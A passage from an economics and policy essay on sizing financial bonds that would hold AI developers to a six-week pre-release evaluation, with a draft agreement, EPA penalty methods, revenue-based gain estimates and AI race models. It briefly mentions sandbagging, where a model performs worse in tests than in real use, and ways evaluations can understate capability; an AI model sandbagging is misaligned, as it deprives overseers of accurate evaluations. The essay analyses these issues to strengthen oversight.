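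In the running example, if the $500 million gain from skipping the test accrues evenly over 42 days, each day of waiting costs the developer about $12 million. Suppose the evaluator finishes all its useful work on day 25 and the panel takes ten days to approve an early release. That delay costs the developer about $120 million without improving safety, so the panel needs a short deadline for its decision.

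The clause also doesn't cover the next model, because the developer can decline to post another bond. To prevent this, a law could require a bond for every model, or the developer could agree to keep one in escrow permanently. At 10 percent a year, a permanent bond of $625 million would cost $62.5 million annually, while posting the same bond for six weeks would cost about $7 million.

### Arguing that a threshold does not apply

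In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy with an unusually precise limit. The company would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK is a benchmark that measures how often a model, under pressure, contradicts what it otherwise says is true.

The following week xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (LessWrong version) quotes the company's explanation that the results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was intended for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

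That is hard to reconcile with another passage in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), where xAI says that customers can use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, so the company ran most of the same tests as for Grok 4. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the release as a violation. A lawyer for xAI could have replied that the policy covers thresholds and procedures that xAI (2025) "may utilize", which falls short of a promise to use them.

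Even if the parties agree on a numerical limit, they can dispute whether a model meets it. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that a later xAI model had a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with its reasoning mode on and 63 percent with it off, so the model would pass or fail a limit between those rates depending on the setting.

A bond that relied on such a threshold would need a clause like this:

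> The limit applies to every model the developer releases, whatever its intended use. The evaluator tests each setting that customers can choose, and the worst result counts.

This clause would have required xAI to withhold Grok Code Fast 1 and to offer Grok 4 Fast only with reasoning switched on. The benefit might have been small. AI Lab Watch, which harshly criticised xAI for the release, also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful goals of its own.

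Thresholds can also be unclear to a developer acting in good faith. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Developers sometimes apply a threshold against their own interest. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the first it had placed there. Even before that finding was final, OpenAI had kept a significant share of its work on Astra on hold until it met a tougher security standard (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). But the decision was OpenAI's own, and a bond has to work on a developer that would rather not find its model dangerous.

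For the six-week test, it is simpler to test every new model than to set a threshold. The parties may then disagree about what counts as new. Google, for example, reassesses an updated model only if the model is noticeably more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A developer under commercial pressure could present a new model as an update to the old one. The agreement should therefore treat any retrained model as new unless the evaluator certifies that the change is minor. This will delay some harmless improvements by several days.

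### Following a less careful rival

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the rival has already raised the risk to the world and limited what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This provision may change in the rewrite.

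Google's version, from April 2026, is looser. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few protections. It may also accept security that only matches that of similar models. Google's stated reason is that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The passage does not require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's weakness.

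In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it is clearly in the lead, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument. If all its competitors are careful, it will wait until it matches their precautions. The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The companies' argument has some merit. If a model that can help design a pathogen is already on sale elsewhere, withholding a similar one for six weeks protects few people. But every developer can make this argument, so once two poorly protected models are on the market, each company can cite the other's as a reason not to improve its own. The company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is comparable to the one already on sale.

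A bond agreement could keep the exception but take the decision away from the developer:

A competitor's conduct does not shorten the waiting period. If a competitor has released a comparable model, the developer may ask the panel for permission to release early. The developer must publish its request and show that the competitor's model has the same dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards.

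These conditions are close to the ones OpenAI already accepts, except that OpenAI now decides for itself whether it has met them.

If the panel refuses, the clause is expensive for the developer. If a rival releases a comparable model on day 10, the developer must wait another 32 days, losing customers, for a test that may no longer prevent much harm. Its gain from breach may also rise well above $500 million, and the $625 million bond would then no longer deter it. The problem would be much smaller if the rival had posted the same bond.

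### Small lapses

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and voluntarily disclosed the lapse. It said the lapse posed minimal risk and the delay had given its teams time to improve the tests. If being three days late had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, it might have rushed the tests or not disclosed the lapse.

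An agreement with several duties should therefore reserve the full forfeiture for the breach that would profit the developer. A late report earns the developer very little, so a small charge is enough to deter it, and the agreement could waive even that charge if the developer reports the lapse within a week and corrects it. This waiver would not suit an early release, which the developer cannot take back.

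Scaling the forfeiture to the number of days skipped would be risky, even though it looks fair. A release on day 41 would then cost about $15 million, one forty-second of the bond, which a developer might willingly pay if a competitor were due to launch the next morning.

### Following the procedure without reducing the risk

A developer can comply fully with a testing commitment and still learn nothing from the tests. It might give the evaluator a slow connection, too little computing power or a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, and then release the model on day 42 whatever the evaluator finds.

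Tests can also be weak without bad faith. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk of a serious underestimate low, but a checker who looked only at the evaluations' dates would have passed them. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, among the problems it studies.

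The agreement can specify the evaluator's access and the minimum content of the test, and it can require the evaluator to publish its findings before the release. These terms make a sham test harder, but they do not make a careless developer act on bad results. For that, the evaluator would need a veto. A veto is easy to enforce with a bond because whether the evaluator signed a release form is a matter of record, even if its reasons for not signing are debatable.

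An unlimited veto, however, would make the bond impossible to size, because the $500 million estimate is for six weeks and nobody could estimate the gain from escaping a delay of unknown length. A limited veto is workable. If the evaluator could extend the wait once, by four weeks, the developer might have to wait 70 days. At the same daily value, the gain from breach would be about $833 million, and the bond with p at 0.8 would be about $1.04 billion. Whether that is worth paying depends on how far one trusts the evaluators, and Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for the kind of outside review it wants.

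The draft below gives no one a veto over the release. The public, the developer's customers and the government would see the findings beforehand and could act on them. The lack of a veto is a weakness, but it keeps the delay at exactly six weeks.

### Who receives the money

Anyone who stands to receive $625 million from a forfeiture has a motive to allege a breach, as does an employer that holds its workers' bonds. This problem could recur even if the money went to a fund for AI safety research, which seems a natural recipient. The organisations that evaluate models also do safety research, so an evaluator might accuse a developer of a breach and later apply to the fund.

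The national treasury is a better recipient of a forfeited bond. A payment of $625 million would transform a research field but is trivial in a large country's budget, so no official would gain much from a false accusation.

The agreement should also have an evaluator report the facts, a separate panel decide whether there was a breach, and an escrow agent hold the money. Their fees should not depend on the outcome, so that none of them gains from finding a breach. The opposite bias is at least as likely, since an evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to overlook a breach. OpenAI has written protocols for its embedded assessors that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. For a bond, it would be safer if the panel chose the evaluator and the developer paid the fee in advance.

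False findings do more than treat a developer unfairly. They also weaken the deterrent, because compliance no longer guarantees that the developer gets its money back. If a compliant developer has a chance q of losing the bond by mistake, it expects V − qB from waiting and V + G − pB from releasing early. It waits if

(p − q)B ≥ G

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.05, the smallest bond that works rises from $625 million to about $667 million. If q were as high as p, no bond would be large enough.

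### A commitment for the six-week test

The agreement for the running example could read as follows:

1. The evaluator confirms in writing when it has full access to the model. That day is day 0. The developer will not release the model before day 42.
2. Release means giving anyone outside the company access to the model, or to a model derived from it, directly or through a partner. Access for the evaluator and for up to 100 testers named to the panel does not count.
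3. Full access means access to the version the developer intends to release, with and without its safeguards, and enough computing power to complete a test plan that the panel has approved.
4. The panel chooses the evaluator, which may have no financial or close personal ties to the developer. The developer pays the evaluator's fee in advance.
5. On day 0 the developer deposits a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files do. If the developer changes the model later, the count restarts, unless the evaluator certifies within five working days that the change is minor.
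6. The evaluator publishes its findings by day 41, omitting only details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. The developer may not block the report. If the report is late, the developer may still release the model on day 42.
7. The model's intended use, its test scores and the conduct of competitors do not shorten the wait. The developer may ask the panel for permission to release early. The panel answers within five working days and publishes its reasons. No answer means no.
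8. The developer may not weaken this agreement without the panel's prior approval. Releasing the model in reliance on an unapproved change is a breach.
9. The developer places $625 million with an escrow agent by day 0. The agent returns it on day 42, unless the panel has opened a case.
10. Anyone may send the panel evidence of a breach. The panel has three members, whom a court appoints for fixed terms. It decides only whether the developer released the model before day 42 without permission, and it rules within 40 days of the alleged release, after hearing the developer.
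11. If the panel finds a breach, the agent pays the $625 million into a public fund, which holds it for ten years for anyone the model injures. The remainder then goes to the treasury.

Clauses 3 and 5 will probably cause the most trouble. A developer and an evaluator can disagree about how much computing power is enough, and day 0 does not begin while they argue. Each day of argument costs the developer about $12 million, so it has a reason to be generous with access. The evaluator has no such reason to hurry, so the panel should also be able to declare access complete.

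The agreement does not cover the developer's internal use of the model, so a company could start using an untested model for its own research on day 0, or earlier, and keep its bond.

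## Estimating the ordinary commercial gain from a breach

The $625 million bond in the draft agreement depends on an assumed gain of $500 million from skipping the six-week test. To set a real bond, a regulator would have to estimate that gain (G) from a developer's accounts.

In those accounts, G is the difference in expected profit between breaching and complying. A breach can raise profit by delaying a cost, avoiding one, or bringing in extra sales. When a developer releases a model early, nearly all the gain comes from extra sales, which are also the hardest part to estimate.

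The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has dealt with the same problem since 1978, when it began basing penalties for air and water pollution on what the violator gained.

### How the EPA calculates a polluter's gain

A factory that puts off buying a required filter can invest the money in something more profitable. Under EPA policy, a civil penalty should take back at least what the violator gained, and the agency adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation. Since 1984 its staff have calculated the gain with a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", mainly to decide what penalty to seek in settlement talks. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists a 2024 version.

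A notice in the Federal Register (2005), the US government's official journal, explains how BEN works. The user enters the cost of the equipment, any other one-time expense and the yearly running costs. They also enter the dates when the violation began, when the company complied and when it will pay the penalty. BEN supplies standard tax rates, inflation figures and a rate of return, and assumes that the company invested whatever it did not spend on compliance.

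Suppose a factory should have installed a $10 million water treatment system at the start of 2022 but installed it at the start of 2024. The system costs $1 million a year to run, payable at the end of each year, and the factory earns 8 percent on its other investments. Without tax and inflation, which BEN would include, the calculation goes like this:

1. To have $10 million at the start of 2024, the factory needs to set aside only $10 million / 1.08², or $8.57 million, at the start of 2022. Delaying the purchase saves it $1.43 million.
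2. The factory never pays the running costs for 2022 and 2023. At the start of 2022 these were worth $1 million / 1.08 + $1 million / 1.08², or $1.78 million.
3. The delayed and avoided costs together come to $3.21 million.
4. If the factory pays its penalty at the start of 2025, it has had three years to earn 8 percent on that sum. The gain has grown to $3.21 million × 1.08³, or $4.04 million.

A penalty of $4.04 million would leave the factory exactly as well off as if it had complied on time.

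The same method gives a very small figure for the six-week test. Suppose the test costs the developer $10 million in staff time and computing power. A developer that releases its model on day 0 and runs the test afterwards delays that cost by six weeks, which is worth about $115,000 at 10 percent a year. If it never runs the test, it saves the whole $10 million, but not the evaluator's fee, which the draft agreement requires it to pay in advance.

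### When a breach brings in extra sales

BEN leaves out extra sales. The EPA considered building a model for them, concluded that this was infeasible, and now examines such gains case by case. In a 2003 white paper, its staff described four kinds of case in which a violator gains more than the costs it saves:

- It wins market share from competitors that obey the rules.
- It sells something illegal, such as a banned pesticide.
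- It starts building or operating before the government has approved the project.
- It runs a plant at a higher capacity than it should have.

Releasing a model on day 20 of a promised 42-day test is most like starting operation before approval.

A panel of economists reviewed the white paper in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage Economic Benefit Advisory Panel* (2005) and found the four categories unhelpful. For the market share category, officials can seldom tell what a violator's share would have been if it had complied, or prove that the violation caused an increase. A bigger share also benefits a company only if it raises profit. The panel thought the other three categories depended too much on unusual circumstances.

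It recommended asking in every case how much the company's profit rose because of the violation. If only costs changed, BEN can calculate the increase. If sales changed too, officials have to study the facts of the case.

The panel also warned that saved costs can overstate the gain when a violation increases sales. For example, a factory can make a product for $120 a unit if it follows the rules and $90 if it doesn't, and customers will pay $100. The factory sells nothing if it complies, but makes a profit of $10,000 if it breaks the rules and sells 1,000 units. Measuring the gain by saved costs, at $30 a unit, would put it at $30,000.

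For an AI developer, the safest approach is to compare two complete profit forecasts, one for each release date, because many buyers of a new model were already paying for the old one. Suppose a developer releases a model six weeks early and customers spend $3 billion on it in that time. If they would otherwise have spent $2.6 billion of that on the old model, early release has brought in only $400 million of extra sales.

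A head start can affect sales long after it ends. The panel gives the example of a company that starts operating six months early in a market where it typically takes a year to reach full sales. The early start affects sales until the date when a company that waited would have reached its full level, 18 months after the early start. If sales grow steadily over that year, the extra sales can be added up in three parts:

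- In the first six months, sales rise from nothing to half their full level, which is worth 1.5 months of full sales.
- In the next six months, sales are always half the full level ahead of where they would have been, which is worth 3 months.
- In the last six months, the difference shrinks from half the full level to nothing, which is worth another 1.5 months.

The total is six months of full sales, the same length as the head start. Slow adoption spreads out the gain without changing its size, provided sales would have reached the same level either way. So a model released six weeks early should bring in about six weeks of its full extra sales, and more only if some customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere stay. The panel thought claims of a permanent change in market share would usually be too speculative to withstand scrutiny.

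Its members also debated whether to measure the gain a violator expected or the gain it actually made, and could not formulate a general rule. The choice is easier for a bond. Expected gain is the better measure because the developer posts the money before anyone knows how well the model will sell, and decides whether to breach based on the gain it expects.

### The panel's advice on harm and detection

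The panel noted that the EPA's policy left out the probability of detection and punishment. It advised the agency to divide the penalty by an estimate of that probability, as the deterrence condition divides G by p.

The panel also urged the EPA to seriously explore basing some penalties on harm. It said that regulators who want an economically efficient amount of pollution should charge the harm divided by the probability of punishment, but that regulators who want to stop violations altogether should base the penalty on the violator's gain. A regulator that requires a safety bond wants to stop every breach, so by the panel's reasoning the bond should be sized to the gain.

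The panel was confident about measuring harm because methods for valuing environmental damage had improved, but it expected those methods to work only for some types of environmental damage. Nobody has a comparable method for AI catastrophes.

### Weekly revenue and the profit on extra sales

Anthropic is a good test case because its plan to sell shares to the public has forced it to publish detailed accounts. It added its third-quarter results to its prospectus on November 2, 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, it had revenue of $16,956 million from July to September, up from $11,555 million in the previous three months. The third quarter has 92 days, so:

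$16,956 million / 92 = $184.3 million a day

$184.3 million × 7 = $1,290 million a week

Six weeks of revenue at that rate is $7.7 billion.

These figures date quickly. Revenue averaged only $889 million a week in the second quarter. The investment research firm Sacra estimates in *Anthropic* that it had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, or about $1,530 million a week.

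The next step is to work out how much of each extra dollar of sales is profit. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter is a poor guide, because much of its spending, such as researchers' salaries and the cost of training the model, would be the same whether it released the model on day 0 or day 42. The estimate should subtract only the costs that rise with sales.

The largest of these costs is computing. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9,863 million for the quarter. Subtracting that from revenue leaves $7,093 million, or 42 percent of revenue. This is close to the second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent estimated by the financial data company PitchBook (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

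The true margin on extra sales could be higher. The computing bill includes work other than serving customers, and if that work accounted for 30 percent of the bill, the margin would be 59 percent. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has also committed to paying for computing capacity years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. If some of that capacity would otherwise sit idle during the six weeks, serving extra customers would cost very little.

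But Anthropic seems to have had little idle capacity in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Extra customers might have forced it to rent even more at those prices. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic also counts the full amount customers pay through cloud marketplaces as revenue. The cloud companies' share therefore has to come out of the margin.

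If all costs rose in proportion to sales, the best available figure would be Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this margin fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third. The estimates below use 42 percent, with 15 and 60 percent as the lower and upper limits.

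### How far sales follow model quality

How much an early release adds to sales depends on how readily customers move to a better model. Anthropic's third quarter offers some evidence. Its quarterly revenue grew 47 percent, down from 144 percent in the second quarter, at a time when rivals had strong models. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets larger, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter.

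The monthly estimates show a more abrupt slowdown. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July, or about 33 percent a month. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the financial blog ZeroHedge calculated growth of only 3.4 to 6.6 percent a month in August and September. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, also concludes that revenue barely grew between July and September.

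Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of this to quality. He thinks Anthropic's models had compared poorly with their competitors for a time. People disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions data retention problems in Anthropic's Fable model and claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter.

Quality is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, OpenAI should have gained what Anthropic lost, but OpenAI seems to have disappointed investors too. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, when the market had guessed nearly $70 billion, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售* (吕, 2026), though that guess may have been too high. Better evidence for a general slowdown comes from Ramp, a business payments company. Its data on more than 85,000 US businesses, described in SaaStr's *The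 Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), show that spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July.

Prices were also falling. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent, so they explain only a small part of the fall in growth from 144 percent. The industry analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading developers can charge even when few customers use them.

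More direct evidence also suggests that many customers can switch quickly. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by usage and 21 percent from subscriptions. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, or about 75 days of sales.

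Customers also switch for reasons unrelated to quality. Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In one week of August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by volume of text processed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But OpenAI had been cutting its prices aggressively, and OpenRouter cautions that volume is not the same as spending.

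A regulator could get better evidence from the developer. For each past release, the developer can compare what individual customers spent in the weeks before and after, and see how much of the increase lasted after a rival's next release. Quarterly totals mix these changes with the effects of price cuts, seasons and market growth. Before it sets the bond, the regulator should ask for the customer spending records and the developer's sales forecasts for the launch.

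### Low, middle and high estimates

The slowdown gives a rough idea of how much a developer loses in sales when rivals have better models. The estimates assume that releasing a better model would win back a similar amount.

Quarterly revenue rose by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second. Price cuts account for $0.6 billion of this shortfall. In the middle case, weaker models account for the remaining $0.8 billion, or about 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about 25 percent of its revenue, so a 5 percent gain is like winning all the business of one of them.

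The high case assumes that Anthropic would have kept growing by 33 percent a month if its models had stayed ahead, rather than the roughly 5 percent it actually grew. After six weeks, revenue would be 48 percent above its starting level at the faster rate and 7 percent above it at the slower rate. The difference averages 19 percent of starting revenue over the six weeks, which rounds to 20 percent. This is a generous estimate of the effect of model quality, because it attributes the entire slowdown to weaker models.

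The low case is 2 percent, on the assumption that most of the slowdown affected the whole market.

In the low case, the extra sales last six weeks, the length of the head start. In the middle case, the customers gained early leave at a steady rate over the following 14 weeks. Those 14 weeks count for half, so the total is equivalent to 13 weeks of full extra sales. In the high case, the customers take 40 weeks to leave, so the total is equivalent to 26 weeks. None of these cases includes a lasting lead over rivals, which could be worth much more.

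The middle estimate is then:

$1,290 million × 5 percent = $64.5 million of extra sales a week

$64.5 million × 13 weeks = $839 million of extra sales

$839 million × 42 percent = $352 million of profit

The table repeats the calculation for the other cases, with the same margin and rounded results.

| Extra sales as a share of revenue | Lasting 6 weeks | Lasting 13 weeks | Lasting 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
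| 2 percent ($26 million a week) | $65 million | $140 million | $280 million |
| 5 percent ($65 million a week) | $160 million | $350 million | $700 million |
| 20 percent ($258 million a week) | $650 million | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |

Including $10 million in saved testing costs or discounting over half a year would barely change these amounts. Tax could matter more. The Federal Register notice says that companies can almost never deduct civil penalties, whereas they owe tax on extra profit. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, the middle estimate would fall to about $280 million. But a company with large past losses may pay little tax, so the pre-tax figures are safer to use.

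The lowest and highest figures in the table are less likely than those between them. If customers move quickly to the best model, an early release will win many of them but lose them just as quickly when a rival releases something better. If they move slowly, the release will win few of them but keep them longer. The more plausible combinations are therefore 20 percent for 6 weeks (a gain of $650 million), 5 percent for 13 weeks ($350 million) and 2 percent for 26 weeks ($280 million). The gain could approach $2.8 billion, however, if customers are easy to win and hard to lose, perhaps because they have rebuilt their software around the new model.

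The profit margin adds more uncertainty. A 15 percent margin lowers the $280 million estimate to about $100 million, and a 60 percent margin raises the $650 million estimate to about $930 million.

Because Anthropic's revenue is changing so fast, a bond agreement should probably express the gain in days of revenue. The middle estimate is about two days, which the regulator could convert into dollars just before each release. At the end-of-October rate, the estimate would already be nearly $420 million.

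The $500 million in the running example is thus somewhat high for a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but still reasonable. For such a company, the ordinary commercial gain from skipping the six-week test is probably between $100 million and $1 billion.

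## Estimating the gain when a breach could win a lasting lead

The commercial estimate of $100 million to $1 billion assumes that the customers gained by an early release eventually leave. A developer may hope for a lasting lead instead. In a frontier race, the leading AI developers compete for large rewards that go to whoever is earlier or more capable, so a six-week head start could help decide which company dominates the industry. Even a slight increase in a developer's chance of dominating could be worth more than all the extra sales.

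### A small chance of a very large prize

Let C be the ordinary commercial gain. Let w be the amount by which a breach raises the developer's chance of winning a lasting lead, and let D be the difference between what the company would be worth if it won and if it lost. Then

G = C + w × D

Suppose the developer would be worth $2 trillion if it won and $500 billion if it lost, so D is $1.5 trillion. If an early release raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, the second part of the gain is 1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Adding the $500 million of commercial gain brings G to $15.5 billion. With p at 0.8, the bond for the six-week test would be about $19.4 billion instead of $625 million.

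If the chance rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, G is $2 billion and the bond quadruples to $2.5 billion. But nobody could observe a change that small in a company's prospects.

D is also hard to observe. It can't be inferred from a company's stock market value alone, because that value is an average over winning and losing, and many values of D fit the same average. A developer with a one-in-three chance of winning the prize above would have a market value of $1 trillion. So would a developer with the same chance that would be worth $1.2 trillion if it won and $900 billion if it lost. For the second developer, D is $300 billion, and a percentage point of added chance of winning is worth $3 billion.

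Market values also move for reasons unrelated to the race. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, and the stock opened 34 percent higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and a companion report. The company's technical position had hardly changed between the pricing and the first trade.

The people who decide whether to breach may also value winning differently from shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A founder might value a lead for the influence it brings, which a share price does not include. However, a company that dominated AI might not get to keep the profits. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political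 risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Economic models can't supply D, but they do show what w depends on. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early one, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
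2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and they matter less to the result when μ is large, because differences in skill then decide most races.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
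5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The two amounts balance when

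s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

Like w × D, the first amount, εse/μ, is a rise in the chance of winning multiplied by how much more winning is worth than losing. The second is the danger that a careless team creates for itself, which reduces the gain from breach.

Suppose five teams compete with e = 1 and μ = 2, and a successful AI is worth $2 trillion. All start at complete safety, and one skips a test that would have prevented half a percentage point of risk, as in the running example. Its chance of winning rises by a quarter of a percentage point, worth $5 billion. The added risk costs it $2 billion on average, because it wins only one race in five, so its net gain is $3 billion. With two teams, it would win half the races, the added risk would cost it $5 billion, and it would gain nothing by skipping the test.

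The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for the same e and μ:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. If μ is 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

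In the model, teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities can, surprisingly, make a race less safe. A leading team that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only the precautions it can take while staying ahead of the second-best team. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows it a safety level of 0.3, and a smaller lead allows less. Publishing the evaluator's findings on day 41, as the draft agreement requires, could therefore do some harm by showing two companies that they are nearly level.

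That result depends on each team choosing its precautions once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain. Developers that release several models a year and watch each other constantly are closer to this second case, and that is a reason to publish the findings.

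Armstrong and colleagues leave out money, customers and time, and nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry. The $3 billion above follows from numbers chosen for convenience. Their explanation of why more competitors raise the gain from breach does carry over. Each competitor has less to lose from its own carelessness, because someone else will probably win.

### What six weeks does to the odds

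A later model is more useful for w in weeks and months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize, and every lab, including the winner, keeps a smaller amount. In Gan's main case, the prize is three times that smaller amount, the same proportion as in the example of a company worth $2 trillion or $500 billion.

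Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08. In a race between three labs, one that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

The same formula gives a lab that is 42 days ahead a 35.7 percent chance, so w is about 2.3 percentage points and w × D is about $35 billion.

To get this number, Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the effect of a head start that would make this rational. He didn't estimate that effect from past races. If being early matters half as much, six weeks are worth $17 billion, and if it matters twice as much, $71 billion. All three figures depend on the labs' spending being rational, so someone who thinks that labs race out of habit or vanity has no reason to accept them.

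A developer far ahead or far behind gains much less from a breach than one in a close contest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper about rival countries, has a similar formula that can be used to compare a frontrunner with a laggard. A boost that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52.5 percent for one of two evenly matched players would raise a 90 percent chance only to 90.9 percent.

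More fundamentally, Gan treats the head start as six weeks of research, but the six-week test doesn't delay a developer's research by that long. The draft agreement leaves internal use unrestricted, so during the test the company can write code with the model, run experiments and begin training a successor. An early release helps it in the longer race mainly by bringing in money, and perhaps some useful feedback from customers.

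The middle commercial estimate was $350 million of extra profit. Anthropic's computing cost about $107 million a day in the third quarter, so that profit would pay for a little over three days of it. If we generously assume that this puts the company three days ahead, its chance of winning rises by about 0.16 percentage points under Gan's formula, which is worth $2.5 billion. Extra computing power usually brings less than proportional progress, so 0.1 percentage points, or $1.5 billion, is a reasonable working figure for the six-week test. That makes G about $2 billion.

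If the agreement also barred internal use during the test, the developer would lose most of six weeks, and w × D could approach $35 billion. That ban would close the draft's most worrying gap, but it would also be by far the most expensive rule to enforce with a bond.

### Whether leads last

All these figures are based on the assumption that a lasting lead is possible. The main argument for this is that if a company's models help to build their successors, the company with the best models should improve fastest, and its early advantage should grow.

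Anthropic's prospectus supports the first half of this. In a passage that Nolan quotes, the company warns investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". PitchBook reports that Claude handles more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its products, and that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI with little human help, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

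Gan's equations show how such a loop could magnify a short delay. At the start of the period he models, six weeks of research covers about 2 percent of the distance to AI that surpasses all human scientists, and at the end it covers about 31 percent. If two labs stayed exactly six weeks apart, the gap in their capabilities would therefore grow from small to very large.

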